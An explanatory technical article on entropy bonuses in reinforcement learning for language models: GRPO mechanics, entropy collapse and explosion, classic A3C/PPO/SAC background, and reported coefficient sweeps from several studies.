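# Entropy bonuses and adaptive entropy targets in language-model reinforcement learning

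## What is policy entropy, and what does an entropy bonus add to training?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the sampling program draws one token from that distribution. Policy entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs, usually lowers policy entropy, sometimes so far that the model gives almost the same answer every time. An entropy bonus is an extra term in the training objective that rewards higher entropy to counter this decline.

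In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks an action in a given state. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old one with that token appended. Appending is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the model's next-token probabilities.

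### One step of training

All the training discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses typical checks. For a maths problem, the model must give its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a program compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's code against a set of test cases. The reasoning that leads to the answer or code is not scored.

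The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample a group of $G$ responses to each from the current model.
2. Check each response. In the simplest case the reward $R_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Turn the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each response did than the others in its group.
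4. Adjust the model's weights so that tokens in responses with positive advantage become more probable and tokens in responses with negative advantage become less probable.

The advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

and every token in response $i$ gets the same value. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With only 1 right out of 16, the lone success gets +3.87. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

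(GRPO is a simplification of Proximal Policy Optimization, PPO, which trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, and saves the memory and computation that the second network would need.)

### Clipping, and on-policy versus off-policy updates

Step 4 hides some machinery. In the form that *DAPO* (2025) uses, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right],$$

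$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th response, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that generated the responses. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how far a token's probability has moved since sampling. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled groups, and the two $\varepsilon$ values set the clipping limits. The original GRPO uses a single $\varepsilon$ for both limits and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (the KL penalty). Several later recipes drop this penalty.

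With both limits at the common setting of 0.2, training raises the probability of a token with a positive advantage until the ratio passes 1.2. Beyond that, the expression is flat and the token contributes no further gradient. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. These limits are meant to keep one batch of samples from moving the model too far. Because they apply to a ratio, they affect tokens very unevenly. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible. DAPO therefore raises only the upper limit, a change called clip-higher, to give unlikely tokens with positive advantage more room to grow. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also adopted clip-higher and found that it helped retain entropy.

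Nobody has settled on a right value for the limits. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a low one cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable; DeepSeek-AI set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in one stage. (That puts the lower limit at −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach, so only very large increases get clipped.)

Clipping does nothing on the first gradient step after sampling, because the current model and the sampling model are still identical and every ratio is exactly 1. Such a step is on-policy. An off-policy update is a gradient step on responses from an earlier version of the model, and it arises because generating responses is slow and trainers want several steps out of each batch. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, give the count:

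$$N_{\text{SGD}}=\frac{D_R}{D_T}\times N_{\text{reuse}},$$

where $D_R$ is the number of prompts per sampling round, $D_T$ the number per gradient step, and $N_{\text{reuse}}$ the number of passes over the batch. Sampling on 64 prompts and updating on 16 at a time gives four steps, of which the last three are off-policy. DeepSeekMath took a single step per round. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone, took sixteen: the trainers generated 8,192 responses, split them at random into mini-batches of 512, and went through these once.

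### Token entropy and response entropy

For a given prefix $s$ (the prompt plus the tokens so far), the entropy of the next-token distribution over the vocabulary $V$ is

$$H(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_{v\in V}\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s).$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is $-0.99\ln 0.99-0.01\ln 0.01\approx 0.056$ nats. An even split between two tokens gives $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ nats, and one among four gives about 1.386. The maximum for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is about 11.9 nats, reached when every token is equally likely.

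He and colleagues chose a target entropy of 0.2 nats per token on average. A model would have that average if every token were a 95-to-5 choice between two options, or if about two tokens in seven were coin flips and the rest were certain. Real text looks more like the coin-flip case, since much of it is easy to predict, such as the end of a word or a number copied from the line above. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found consistently higher entropy at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however".

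Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured an entropy of about 0.37 nats per token in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, before training it. After GRPO training with one gradient step per batch, the entropy was 0.12. With four steps per batch, it was 0.018, about the entropy of one fair coin flip every 39 tokens. These measurements depend on the sampling temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and lowers its entropy without changing the weights.

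All of these figures are averages over tokens. The entropy of whole responses is a different quantity. It treats each complete response as one outcome and asks how spread out the probability is over all possible responses, and the chain rule for entropy connects it to the token values:

$$H(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

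Response entropy is the sum of the per-token entropies along the response, so it depends heavily on length. At 0.2 nats per token, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning has about 2,000 nats of entropy. If a model learned to write twice as much with half the entropy per token, the per-token entropy on the usual training chart would halve, but response entropy would stay the same.

Training code usually measures the average entropy per token. Jin and colleagues define policy entropy that way, and He and colleagues use the same kind of average in their loss. It takes little extra computation, because the model already computes the full next-token distribution at every position, and it doesn't vary with response length the way the sum over tokens does. But it doesn't distinguish variety in wording from variety in approach. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model can produce many differently worded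 solutions that all follow the same strategy.

### The objective with a bonus

Adding the bonus takes one term:

$$J_{\text{total}}(\theta)=J(\theta)+\lambda\,\bar H(\theta),$$

where $\bar H$ is the average token entropy over the sampled responses and $\lambda$ is the entropy coefficient. (Papers often write α or β for it. They also speak of an "entropy loss", since most code minimises a loss and the bonus then enters with a minus sign.) A positive $\lambda$ favours spread-out distributions. A negative one hastens collapse, which Jin and colleagues used on purpose in one experiment. The term takes no account of whether a response is right. It also acts only on the prefixes that the model happened to sample: the usual gradient flattens the distribution at those positions and ignores how a different token there would have changed the rest of the response. Raising $\bar H$ this way is thus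 not quite the same as maximising response entropy, even after allowing for length.

An entropy coefficient of $\lambda=0.001$ can give bonuses of different strengths in different papers, in large part because the papers average over tokens differently. *DAPO* and He and colleagues average over all tokens together, whereas *DeepSeekMath* averages within each response first and then across responses. Suppose a group has two responses, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 9,000. If the bonus follows the pooled average, every token has a weight of 1/10,000. If it follows the per-response average, each token has a weight of 1/2,000 in the short response and 1/18,000 in the long one, so the same $\lambda$ weights the short response's tokens nine times as heavily. If an implementation summed the entropy over each response but averaged the reward part over tokens, the bonus for 10,000-token responses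 would be 10,000 times stronger than if it averaged both.

The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the size of the advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantages have a typical size of about one at any reward scale. In an algorithm that skips this division, multiplying all rewards by ten would cut the bonus's relative strength to a tenth.

When every response to a prompt gets the same reward, their advantages are all zero. Such a group adds nothing to the reward part of the gradient, but the entropy bonus still acts on its tokens. If half of a batch consists of these groups, and lengths are similar, the bonus has roughly twice the relative weight it would have in a batch without them. The share of these groups changes as the model improves, so the relative weight of the bonus changes even if $\lambda$ is constant. He et al. describe this as a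 possible source of instability and remove zero-advantage groups from their training batches for that reason.

### Entropy collapse

Some fall in entropy is just what learning looks like, since a model that has found out how to solve a problem ought to be surer of its next step. Entropy collapse is the name for a fall toward zero, after which sampled responses differ little from each other. Practitioners worry when it comes early, while there is still a lot to learn. (Its causes lie mostly in how the update treats tokens that are already likely.)

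The link between low entropy and similar samples is well supported, at least for wording. Jin and colleagues trained the same model with four values of $\lambda$, including zero and a negative value, and measured the share of distinct word sequences in its answers to AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Within each run, this share rose and fell with entropy (average rank correlation 0.88). Two quantities that both fall during training would correlate even if they were unrelated, but with the largest $\lambda$, entropy rose late in training and diversity rose with it, which makes a coincidence of trends less likely.

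GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of samples, so it learns little when the samples are too similar. If a model solves a problem half the time and its 16 attempts are independent, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is about 1 in 33,000. If the attempts are near-copies of one another, they nearly always get the same result, which makes their advantages zero. *DAPO* and *Scaling Up RL* filter out groups with uniform results, which keeps them from diluting the batch but doesn't make the samples more varied. Zero advantages don't always indicate entropy collapse, since sixteen quite different correct proofs also have zero advantage, though *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes collapse as arising when a prompt's responses are uniformly optimal. He and colleagues add that a model in a low-entropy state becomes resistant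 to further updates, so its test scores stop changing even as training continues.

Two measures of accuracy show the harm from low entropy in different ways. Avg@k is the mean accuracy over $k$ sampled answers per problem, and pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of the $k$ answers solves. If the model solves problem $j$ with probability $p_j$ and the samples are independent, the expected avg@k is the mean of $p_j$ over the problems, and the expected pass@k is the mean of $1-(1-p_j)^k$. Suppose that on a test with two problems, one model solves each problem half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both models have an expected avg@8 of 50%, but the expected pass@8 is 99.6% for the first model and 50% for the second. Only the first model produces correct answers to the second problem that further training can reinforce.

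Practitioners worry that when entropy collapses, avg@k will rise as the model becomes reliable on problems it could already solve, while pass@k stalls or drops. Jin and colleagues' four-step run shows this pattern on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Avg@64 rose from 43.8% to 72.1%, and pass@64 fell from 95.6% to 90.8%. Their one-step run, which kept more of its entropy, reached 78.1% on avg@64 and 96.8% on pass@64. The two runs also differ in the number of off-policy updates, so we can't tell from this comparison whether those updates or the lower entropy caused the four-step run's worse results. Whether higher entropy improves accuracy in general is a separate question. On AIME 2024, both runs scored 63.3% on pass@64, but the test has only 30 problems, so a single lucky answer moves that score by 3.3 points.

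## Why did entropy bonuses work in classic deep reinforcement learning?

Williams and Peng proposed the entropy bonus in 1991, in *Function Optimization Using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, and found it particularly helpful on tasks that need hierarchical behaviour. From 2016 it became common in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learned to play video games and control simulated robots. Researchers argued that it keeps the agent (the program in training) exploring and makes the optimisation problem easier. Both claims have some support, but it comes from tasks that differ from language modelling in important ways.

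### From A3C to PPO

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of an agent gather experience in parallel. The network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic predicts the reward still to come. The actor follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(R_t-V(s_t)\big)+\lambda\,\nabla_\theta H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),$$

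where $R_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onward and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction. This is essentially the bonus that language-model training later borrowed.

On Atari games, Mnih and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01. An Atari joystick has nine positions and one button, so the agent never has more than 18 actions, and its entropy can't exceed $\ln 18\approx 2.89$ nats. The bonus is therefore at most 0.029 per step. On simulated robots, they set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. An action in these tasks is a list of real numbers, such as one force per joint, and the policy is a normal distribution over such lists.

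PPO kept the bonus as an optional term. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used a bonus coefficient of 0.01 on 49 Atari games but left the bonus out on seven simulated robot tasks, where PPO still beat the competing methods on almost all of them. The robot policies drew their actions from a normal distribution, which keeps producing varied actions as long as its spread stays above zero, so the agent could explore without a bonus.

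| Algorithm | Tasks | Size of the action space | Entropy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | Atari | at most 18 actions | 0.01 |
| A3C | simulated robots | continuous | 0.0001 |
| PPO | Atari | at most 18 actions | 0.01 |
| PPO | simulated robots | continuous | none |

One explanation is that entropy bonuses helped agents explore. A policy-gradient agent learns only from actions it has tried. If it finds a mediocre reward early, each success makes the same actions more likely, until it rarely tries anything else. The bonus counteracts this narrowing. In the A3C paper, Mnih and colleagues found that it improved exploration by discouraging early convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) still presents PPO's bonus as an aid to exploration. However, neither the A3C paper nor the PPO paper compares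 runs with and without the bonus, so we can't tell from them how much it contributed.

### Easier optimisation

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, suspected that exploration only partly explained why entropy bonuses help. They reasoned that a bonus can help only by making the estimated gradient less noisy or by changing the shape of the objective that training maximizes. To isolate the second effect, they chose a problem small enough to compute the gradient exactly, without sampling.

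In one experiment, an agent started in the top left corner of a 5 × 5 grid and had four actions. Always going right led to a small reward, and always going down led to a larger one. Exact gradient ascent settled on the smaller reward from about 25% of random initial policies. Adding an entropy bonus and shrinking it during training reduced this to 0%. Sampling luck can't explain the difference, because the gradients were computed exactly rather than estimated from samples.

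They then examined the objective around the bad solution by moving the parameters slightly in many random directions. Without an entropy bonus, the surface was almost flat and no direction improved the objective, but with the bonus, many directions did. The straight line between the two solutions crossed a valley of poor policies, which became a smooth path when the bonus was combined with a more random policy.

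In their second set of experiments, on simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues varied the spread of the policy's normal distribution directly instead of adding an entropy bonus. More random policies learned faster on two walking and hopping tasks, but the researchers stress that such effects depend on the environment. The evidence that entropy makes optimisation easier is therefore clear on a toy problem but less consistent elsewhere.

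There is also a theoretical case. Mei and colleagues (2020) studied softmax policies, which turn raw scores into probabilities as a language model does, and proved that an entropy bonus can speed up their convergence. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derived similar bounds for responses of limited length. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient. Without a bonus, the shortfall from the best achievable reward is at most

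$$\frac{g}{C},$$

where $C$ is proportional to the probability of the policy's most likely optimal response. With a bonus, the bound is

$$\frac{g^2}{2\lambda C_\lambda}+\text{bias},$$

where $C_\lambda$ is a similar constant and the bias grows with $\lambda$ (and with the size of the vocabulary).

A small step of gradient ascent on a smooth function gains an amount proportional to $g^2$. Under the first bound, $g^2$ may be as small as the square of the remaining shortfall, so progress slows near the optimum and the shortfall shrinks roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ steps. Cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many steps. Under the second bound, where the shortfall is measured against the best sum of reward and bonus, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of what remains, so every further tenfold cut takes the same number of steps.

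These rates assume exact gradients and constants that stay well above zero. Training with the bonus also converges faster to a slightly different policy, since the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus usually doesn't maximize reward alone. That is a good reason to shrink the bonus over time, as in the grid experiment.

### Entropy now and entropy later

In A3C and PPO, the bonus at each step concerns only the current distribution. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning goes further and treats entropy as part of the reward:

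$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

The two objectives look alike, but the maximum-entropy objective also gives an action credit for the policy's entropy in the states it leads to. Suppose an agent must turn left or right, and every route earns the same reward. A left turn leads to three more choices among four actions each, while a right turn leads to only one possible action at each step. A per-step bonus favours an even split at the junction, which has the highest entropy there. Under the maximum-entropy objective, the best policy makes all routes equally likely. There are $4^3=64$ routes on the left and one on the right, so the agent turns left with probability 64/65.

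Ahmed and colleagues used the maximum-entropy form in their grid, so their result does not directly apply to the per-step bonus that language-model training normally uses.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced, is the best-known maximum-entropy algorithm. Its critic learns a "soft" action value,

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-\lambda\log\pi(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big],$$

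where $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The average of $-\log\pi$ is entropy, so the entropy of every later state feeds into $Q$. The entropy of the current state is missing from this formula; as *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) points out, it enters when the policy is improved. That step moves the policy toward

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

If two actions differ in value by 0.1 and $\lambda=0.1$, the better one gets 73% of the probability. At $\lambda=0.01$, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1.

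SAC did well on hard control problems. On a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, its results varied much less across five runs than those of a deterministic variant. But the variant lacked both the random policy and the entropy term, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### An automatic coefficient

The one awkward setting in the original SAC was the entropy coefficient. The bonus's relative strength depends on the scale of the rewards, so a coefficient that suits one task can fail on another. Haarnoja and colleagues found that when rewards were too small relative to the bonus on a simulated four-legged walker, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward. When rewards were too large, it learned quickly but then became nearly deterministic and got stuck.

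Schulman and colleagues, who introduced PPO, had already tried adapting a coefficient, but to control KL divergence rather than entropy. One version of PPO penalises the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how far an update has moved the probabilities. After each update, they doubled the penalty's coefficient if the divergence was more than 1.5 times its target, and halved it if the divergence was below the target divided by 1.5. On the robot tasks, the best adaptive setting scored 0.74 on a normalised scale, against 0.72 for the best fixed coefficient and 0.82 for clipping.

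Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, applied the same general idea to entropy but derived the rule from a constraint. The user no longer chooses how much entropy is worth, only how much there should be:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]\ge H_{\text{target}}\ \text{ for every } t.$$

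The constraint applies to the average entropy over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random where the choice is unclear.

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a price $\lambda\ge 0$ to it. For a single step, this gives

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]-\lambda H_{\text{target}}.$$

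For a fixed $\lambda$, the last term is constant, and the inner problem is ordinary reward plus an entropy bonus. The entropy coefficient is thus the price of the constraint. (For a task with many steps, Haarnoja and colleagues start at the last step and work backward. This is where the future entropy in $Q$ comes from. They then replace the separate price for each step with a single one.)

To find the price, hold the policy fixed and minimise

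$$J(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\lambda H_{\text{target}}\big].$$

Its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is the measured entropy minus the target. With learning rate $\eta$ and measured entropy $\hat H$, gradient descent gives

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda-\eta\,(\hat H-H_{\text{target}})\big).$$

$\lambda$ rises when entropy is below the target and falls when it is above. With $\eta=0.001$, a shortfall of 0.3 nats that lasts for 100 updates raises $\lambda$ by 0.03. The rule sets a floor on entropy and doesn't penalize high entropy. If entropy stays above the target on its own, $\lambda$ drops to zero and the bonus disappears. Haarnoja and colleagues expected this to be rare, because the policy with the highest reward is normally deterministic and training tends to push entropy down to the floor.

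In theory, the policy should be fully optimised before each change to the entropy coefficient, but SAC alternates single gradient steps on the policy and the coefficient. The convergence guarantee for this shortcut requires convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the shortcut still worked. In their benchmarks, SAC with automatic adjustment performed well on every task without the per-task tuning that a fixed coefficient needed.

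The user still has to choose a target, which for continuous control is customarily minus the number of action dimensions. The target is −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) uses −18 for its underwater vehicle controller. Entropy can be negative here because it is computed from a probability density, which can exceed 1. A uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37 has an entropy of −1 nat, the target for each dimension, while the full action range from −1 to 1 has width 2. The target therefore corresponds to moderate random variation around a preferred action.

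With discrete actions, entropy is never negative, so a negative target would never do anything. Christodoulou's discrete version of SAC (2019) uses a fixed fraction of $\log|A|$ instead, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Half of the maximum for 18 actions, for example, would be about 1.45 nats. (The target that He and colleagues chose for a language model is less than 2% of the maximum.)

### What made these tasks suitable

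Both kinds of target depend only on the size of the action space, which works when most actions are worth trying. With 4 or 18 actions, a push toward equal probabilities gives each neglected action a noticeable probability, and one of them may well be useful. A language model chooses among 100,000 tokens or more, and in most positions only a few make sense.

An entropy bonus may still help when the action space is large. Shen tested a bonus on an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. It improved results when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were. This is only one test, but it suggests that the number of good actions matters as well as the number of bad ones.

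Classic agents also usually start from random weights, so their policies are close to random and their entropy is already high. The bonus only has to slow its decline. By contrast, a language model has learned to predict the next token on a massive body of text before reinforcement learning begins, as Yang and colleagues describe. The maths model that Jin and colleagues trained started at only about 3% of its maximum entropy. Most of that gap reflects knowledge of which tokens don't fit, and a push toward the uniform distribution works against it.

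Finally, random actions in games and robot control are often harmless. A3C's Atari agent repeated each action for four frames before choosing again, so it could often correct a wasted move immediately. A robot that applies slightly too much force at one joint moves nearly as it would have otherwise, though Haarnoja and colleagues note that too many falls will damage a real walking robot. After training, Haarnoja and colleagues could also remove the randomness by taking the mean action, which generally scored higher than sampling. Tokens have no mean, and tokens with neighbouring numbers in the vocabulary may be unrelated. An unsuitable token also stays in the text and affects every later prediction, so language models largely lack this tolerance for random actions too.

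## What happens when a fixed entropy bonus is added to language-model training?

The A3C and PPO agents that learned Atari games used an entropy coefficient of 0.01. In two coefficient sweeps on language models, that value caused an entropy explosion, a runaway rise in which the model puts growing probability on unsuitable tokens and its accuracy falls. With much smaller coefficients, entropy fell much as it would have without a bonus. Some researchers found a value in between that kept entropy up, but this value differed between setups and didn't always improve accuracy.

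### Five coefficients on one model

He and colleagues tested five entropy-bonus coefficients, from 0.0001 to 0.01, on Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters. They had built it from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek-AI had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They trained it in stages, raising the context length (the maximum length of a response) with each stage. The tests started from the model at the end of stage 1, which had a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and used the stage 2 limit of about 16,000.

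In each round, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, or 1,024 in all. The trainers split the prompts into two mini-batches of 32 and took one gradient step on each, so the second step was off-policy. All runs used a sampling temperature of 1 and no KL penalty, and differed only in $\lambda$.

With $\lambda=0.0001$, entropy kept decreasing toward zero. With 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down. The larger the coefficient, the faster entropy rose. (He and colleagues call the breakdown "model collapse". This is easy to confuse with entropy collapse, which is the opposite failure.)

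The bonus that destroyed the model was five times larger than one that was too weak. A finer search might have found a value between 0.0001 and 0.0005 that kept entropy level, at least for a while. The 0.0005 run took longer to blow up than the 0.01 run, so if He and colleagues had stopped early enough, 0.0005 might have looked like a good choice.

The sweep also covers only training with two gradient steps per round. When He and colleagues took a single step per round in other experiments, entropy declined only gradually even without a bonus. They didn't sweep coefficients in that setting, so a fixed bonus may be easier to tune when all updates are on-policy.

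### The same coefficient on different data

In a separate test, He and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.001 and changed only the training data, from one set of maths problems to another. Entropy fell steadily throughout training on the original dataset but rose steadily on the new one.

He and colleagues don't identify which property of the data made the difference. It may have been the share of prompts whose responses all get the same reward, since that share changes the relative weight of the bonus. They describe the two-dataset test as preliminary, so it may have come before they began to filter out such prompts. The model may also have become confident more quickly on one dataset than on the other.

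Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, cite He and colleagues for the claim that a slight change of base model or dataset can turn a tuned coefficient from beneficial to harmful. That claim goes slightly further than the result. The two-dataset test didn't vary the model, and although the direction of entropy reversed, He and colleagues don't say whether accuracy did too.

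Zhang and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to supporting the claim about accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a general model with 4 billion parameters, on an easy dataset (GSM8K, a set of school maths problems) and on a hard one (competition problems from AIME and AMC). A larger coefficient raised accuracy on the hard dataset but lowered it on the easy one. So a coefficient tuned on competition problems may well reduce accuracy on school maths, even with the same model.

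### Runs in which a middle value worked

Another result in the same report from He and colleagues seems to contradict their sweep. In earlier runs, entropy often dropped quickly, so they added a bonus to slow the drop, trying coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005. The larger coefficient prevented entropy collapse more effectively and led to higher scores on the test benchmarks. In the later sweep, entropy exploded with both coefficients.

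These results can both be correct, since the runs probably differed in more than $\lambda$. The sweep started from a model that had already been through one stage of reinforcement learning, during which He and colleagues kept its entropy from falling much below 0.2 nats. They don't describe the starting model or the data of the early runs in the same detail. If the early runs used data on which entropy tends to fall, like the original dataset in the two-dataset test, a coefficient of 0.005 could have been about right. The early runs may also have been too short for entropy to explode.

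In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four coefficients for the entropy bonus. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, 0.005 kept it stable, and 0.01 made it explode. This is the clearest case of an intermediate coefficient having the intended effect on entropy.

The run with stable entropy was no more accurate than the baselines that Cui and colleagues compared it with. They had expected that preserving entropy would let the model keep improving, because in their runs without entropy control, accuracy levelled off as entropy ran out. They think the bonus failed because it is too crude, and they went on to develop methods that act on a small fraction of tokens. Even with those methods, they saw no clear relationship between the entropy level they imposed and the model's performance.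 The coefficient of 0.005 may simply have held entropy at a level that wasn't useful for that model.

The two sweeps point to different stable ranges for $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.001$, the bonus barely affected entropy for Cui and colleagues but broke the model for He and colleagues. The stable range for Cui and colleagues' setup lies somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, while the range for He and colleagues' setup, if it has one at all, lies between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Moving a good value from Cui and colleagues' setup to He and colleagues' would therefore make entropy explode, and moving one the other way would most likely let it collapse.

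### Later runs

Zhang and colleagues also tried a much larger coefficient, 0.1. On both of their datasets, accuracy suddenly dropped and the average response became much longer. They interpret this as a sign of entropy explosion, which is reasonable because a model that often picks unsuitable tokens may also fail to finish its answers. However, the plots for these runs show accuracy and length rather than entropy.

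In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) added an entropy term directly to GRPO's objective as a baseline for their own method. They trained on DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and report that entropy exploded and made the policy unstable. The baseline still outscored plain GRPO on most tests.

The gain was large for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model from the same family as the one He and colleagues started from. Averaged over six maths benchmarks and three values of $k$, avg@k was 40.8% with the bonus and 34.9% without it, and pass@k was 65.3% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. The bonus run had the higher avg@k in all 18 comparisons, though these aren't independent because they use three values of $k$ on each of the six benchmarks.

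But plain GRPO lowered the model's average score, which was 37.8% before any training. Adding the bonus raised the score by six points over plain GRPO, but that was only three points above the untrained model. Cao and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and models of this family tend to write far more than that. He and colleagues put the average at over 10,000 tokens on AIME 2024. Much of the training may therefore have taught the model to fit its reasoning within the limit.

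On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the difference was smaller. Mean avg@16 over the six benchmarks was 39.6% with the bonus and 38.7% with plain GRPO. The largest gain was four points on AMC 2023, and the bonus run scored slightly lower on OlympiadBench. Its pass@16 was higher on four benchmarks and lower on two.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the kind of explosion He and colleagues saw, in which the model stops working. Cao and colleagues may be using "explosion" for any steep rise in entropy, including one that leaves the model usable. They might also have tested a version of the model from before the worst of the rise. Either way, their result is a reason to check accuracy before treating high entropy as a failure.

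In another run, which used a constant coefficient, Shen observed that entropy was stable at first but fluctuated drastically after step 200, while performance stopped improving. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) shows the extreme case, in which a bonus drives the policy to a uniform distribution, so the model picks tokens at random.

The table lists the runs with the most complete descriptions. "Not stated" means that the researchers don't give the detail alongside the result.

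| Source | Model | Training data | $\lambda$ | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, sweep | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B after stage 1 | maths | 0.0001 | fell toward zero | not stated |
| He and colleagues, sweep | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B after stage 1 | maths | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | rose sharply, sooner with larger $\lambda$ | model broke down |
| He and colleagues, two datasets | not stated | original maths set | 0.001 | fell steadily | not stated |
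| He and colleagues, two datasets | not stated | new maths set | 0.001 | rose steadily | not stated |
| He and colleagues, early runs | not stated | not stated | 0.001 | less well preserved | lower |
| He and colleagues, early runs | not stated | not stated | 0.005 | better preserved | higher |
| Cui and colleagues | not stated | not stated | 0.0001, 0.001 | little affected | not stated |
| Cui and colleagues | not stated | not stated | 0.005 | stable | no better than other baselines |
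| Cui and colleagues | not stated | not stated | 0.01 | exploded | not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | GSM8K | 0.1 | explosion inferred | sudden drop |
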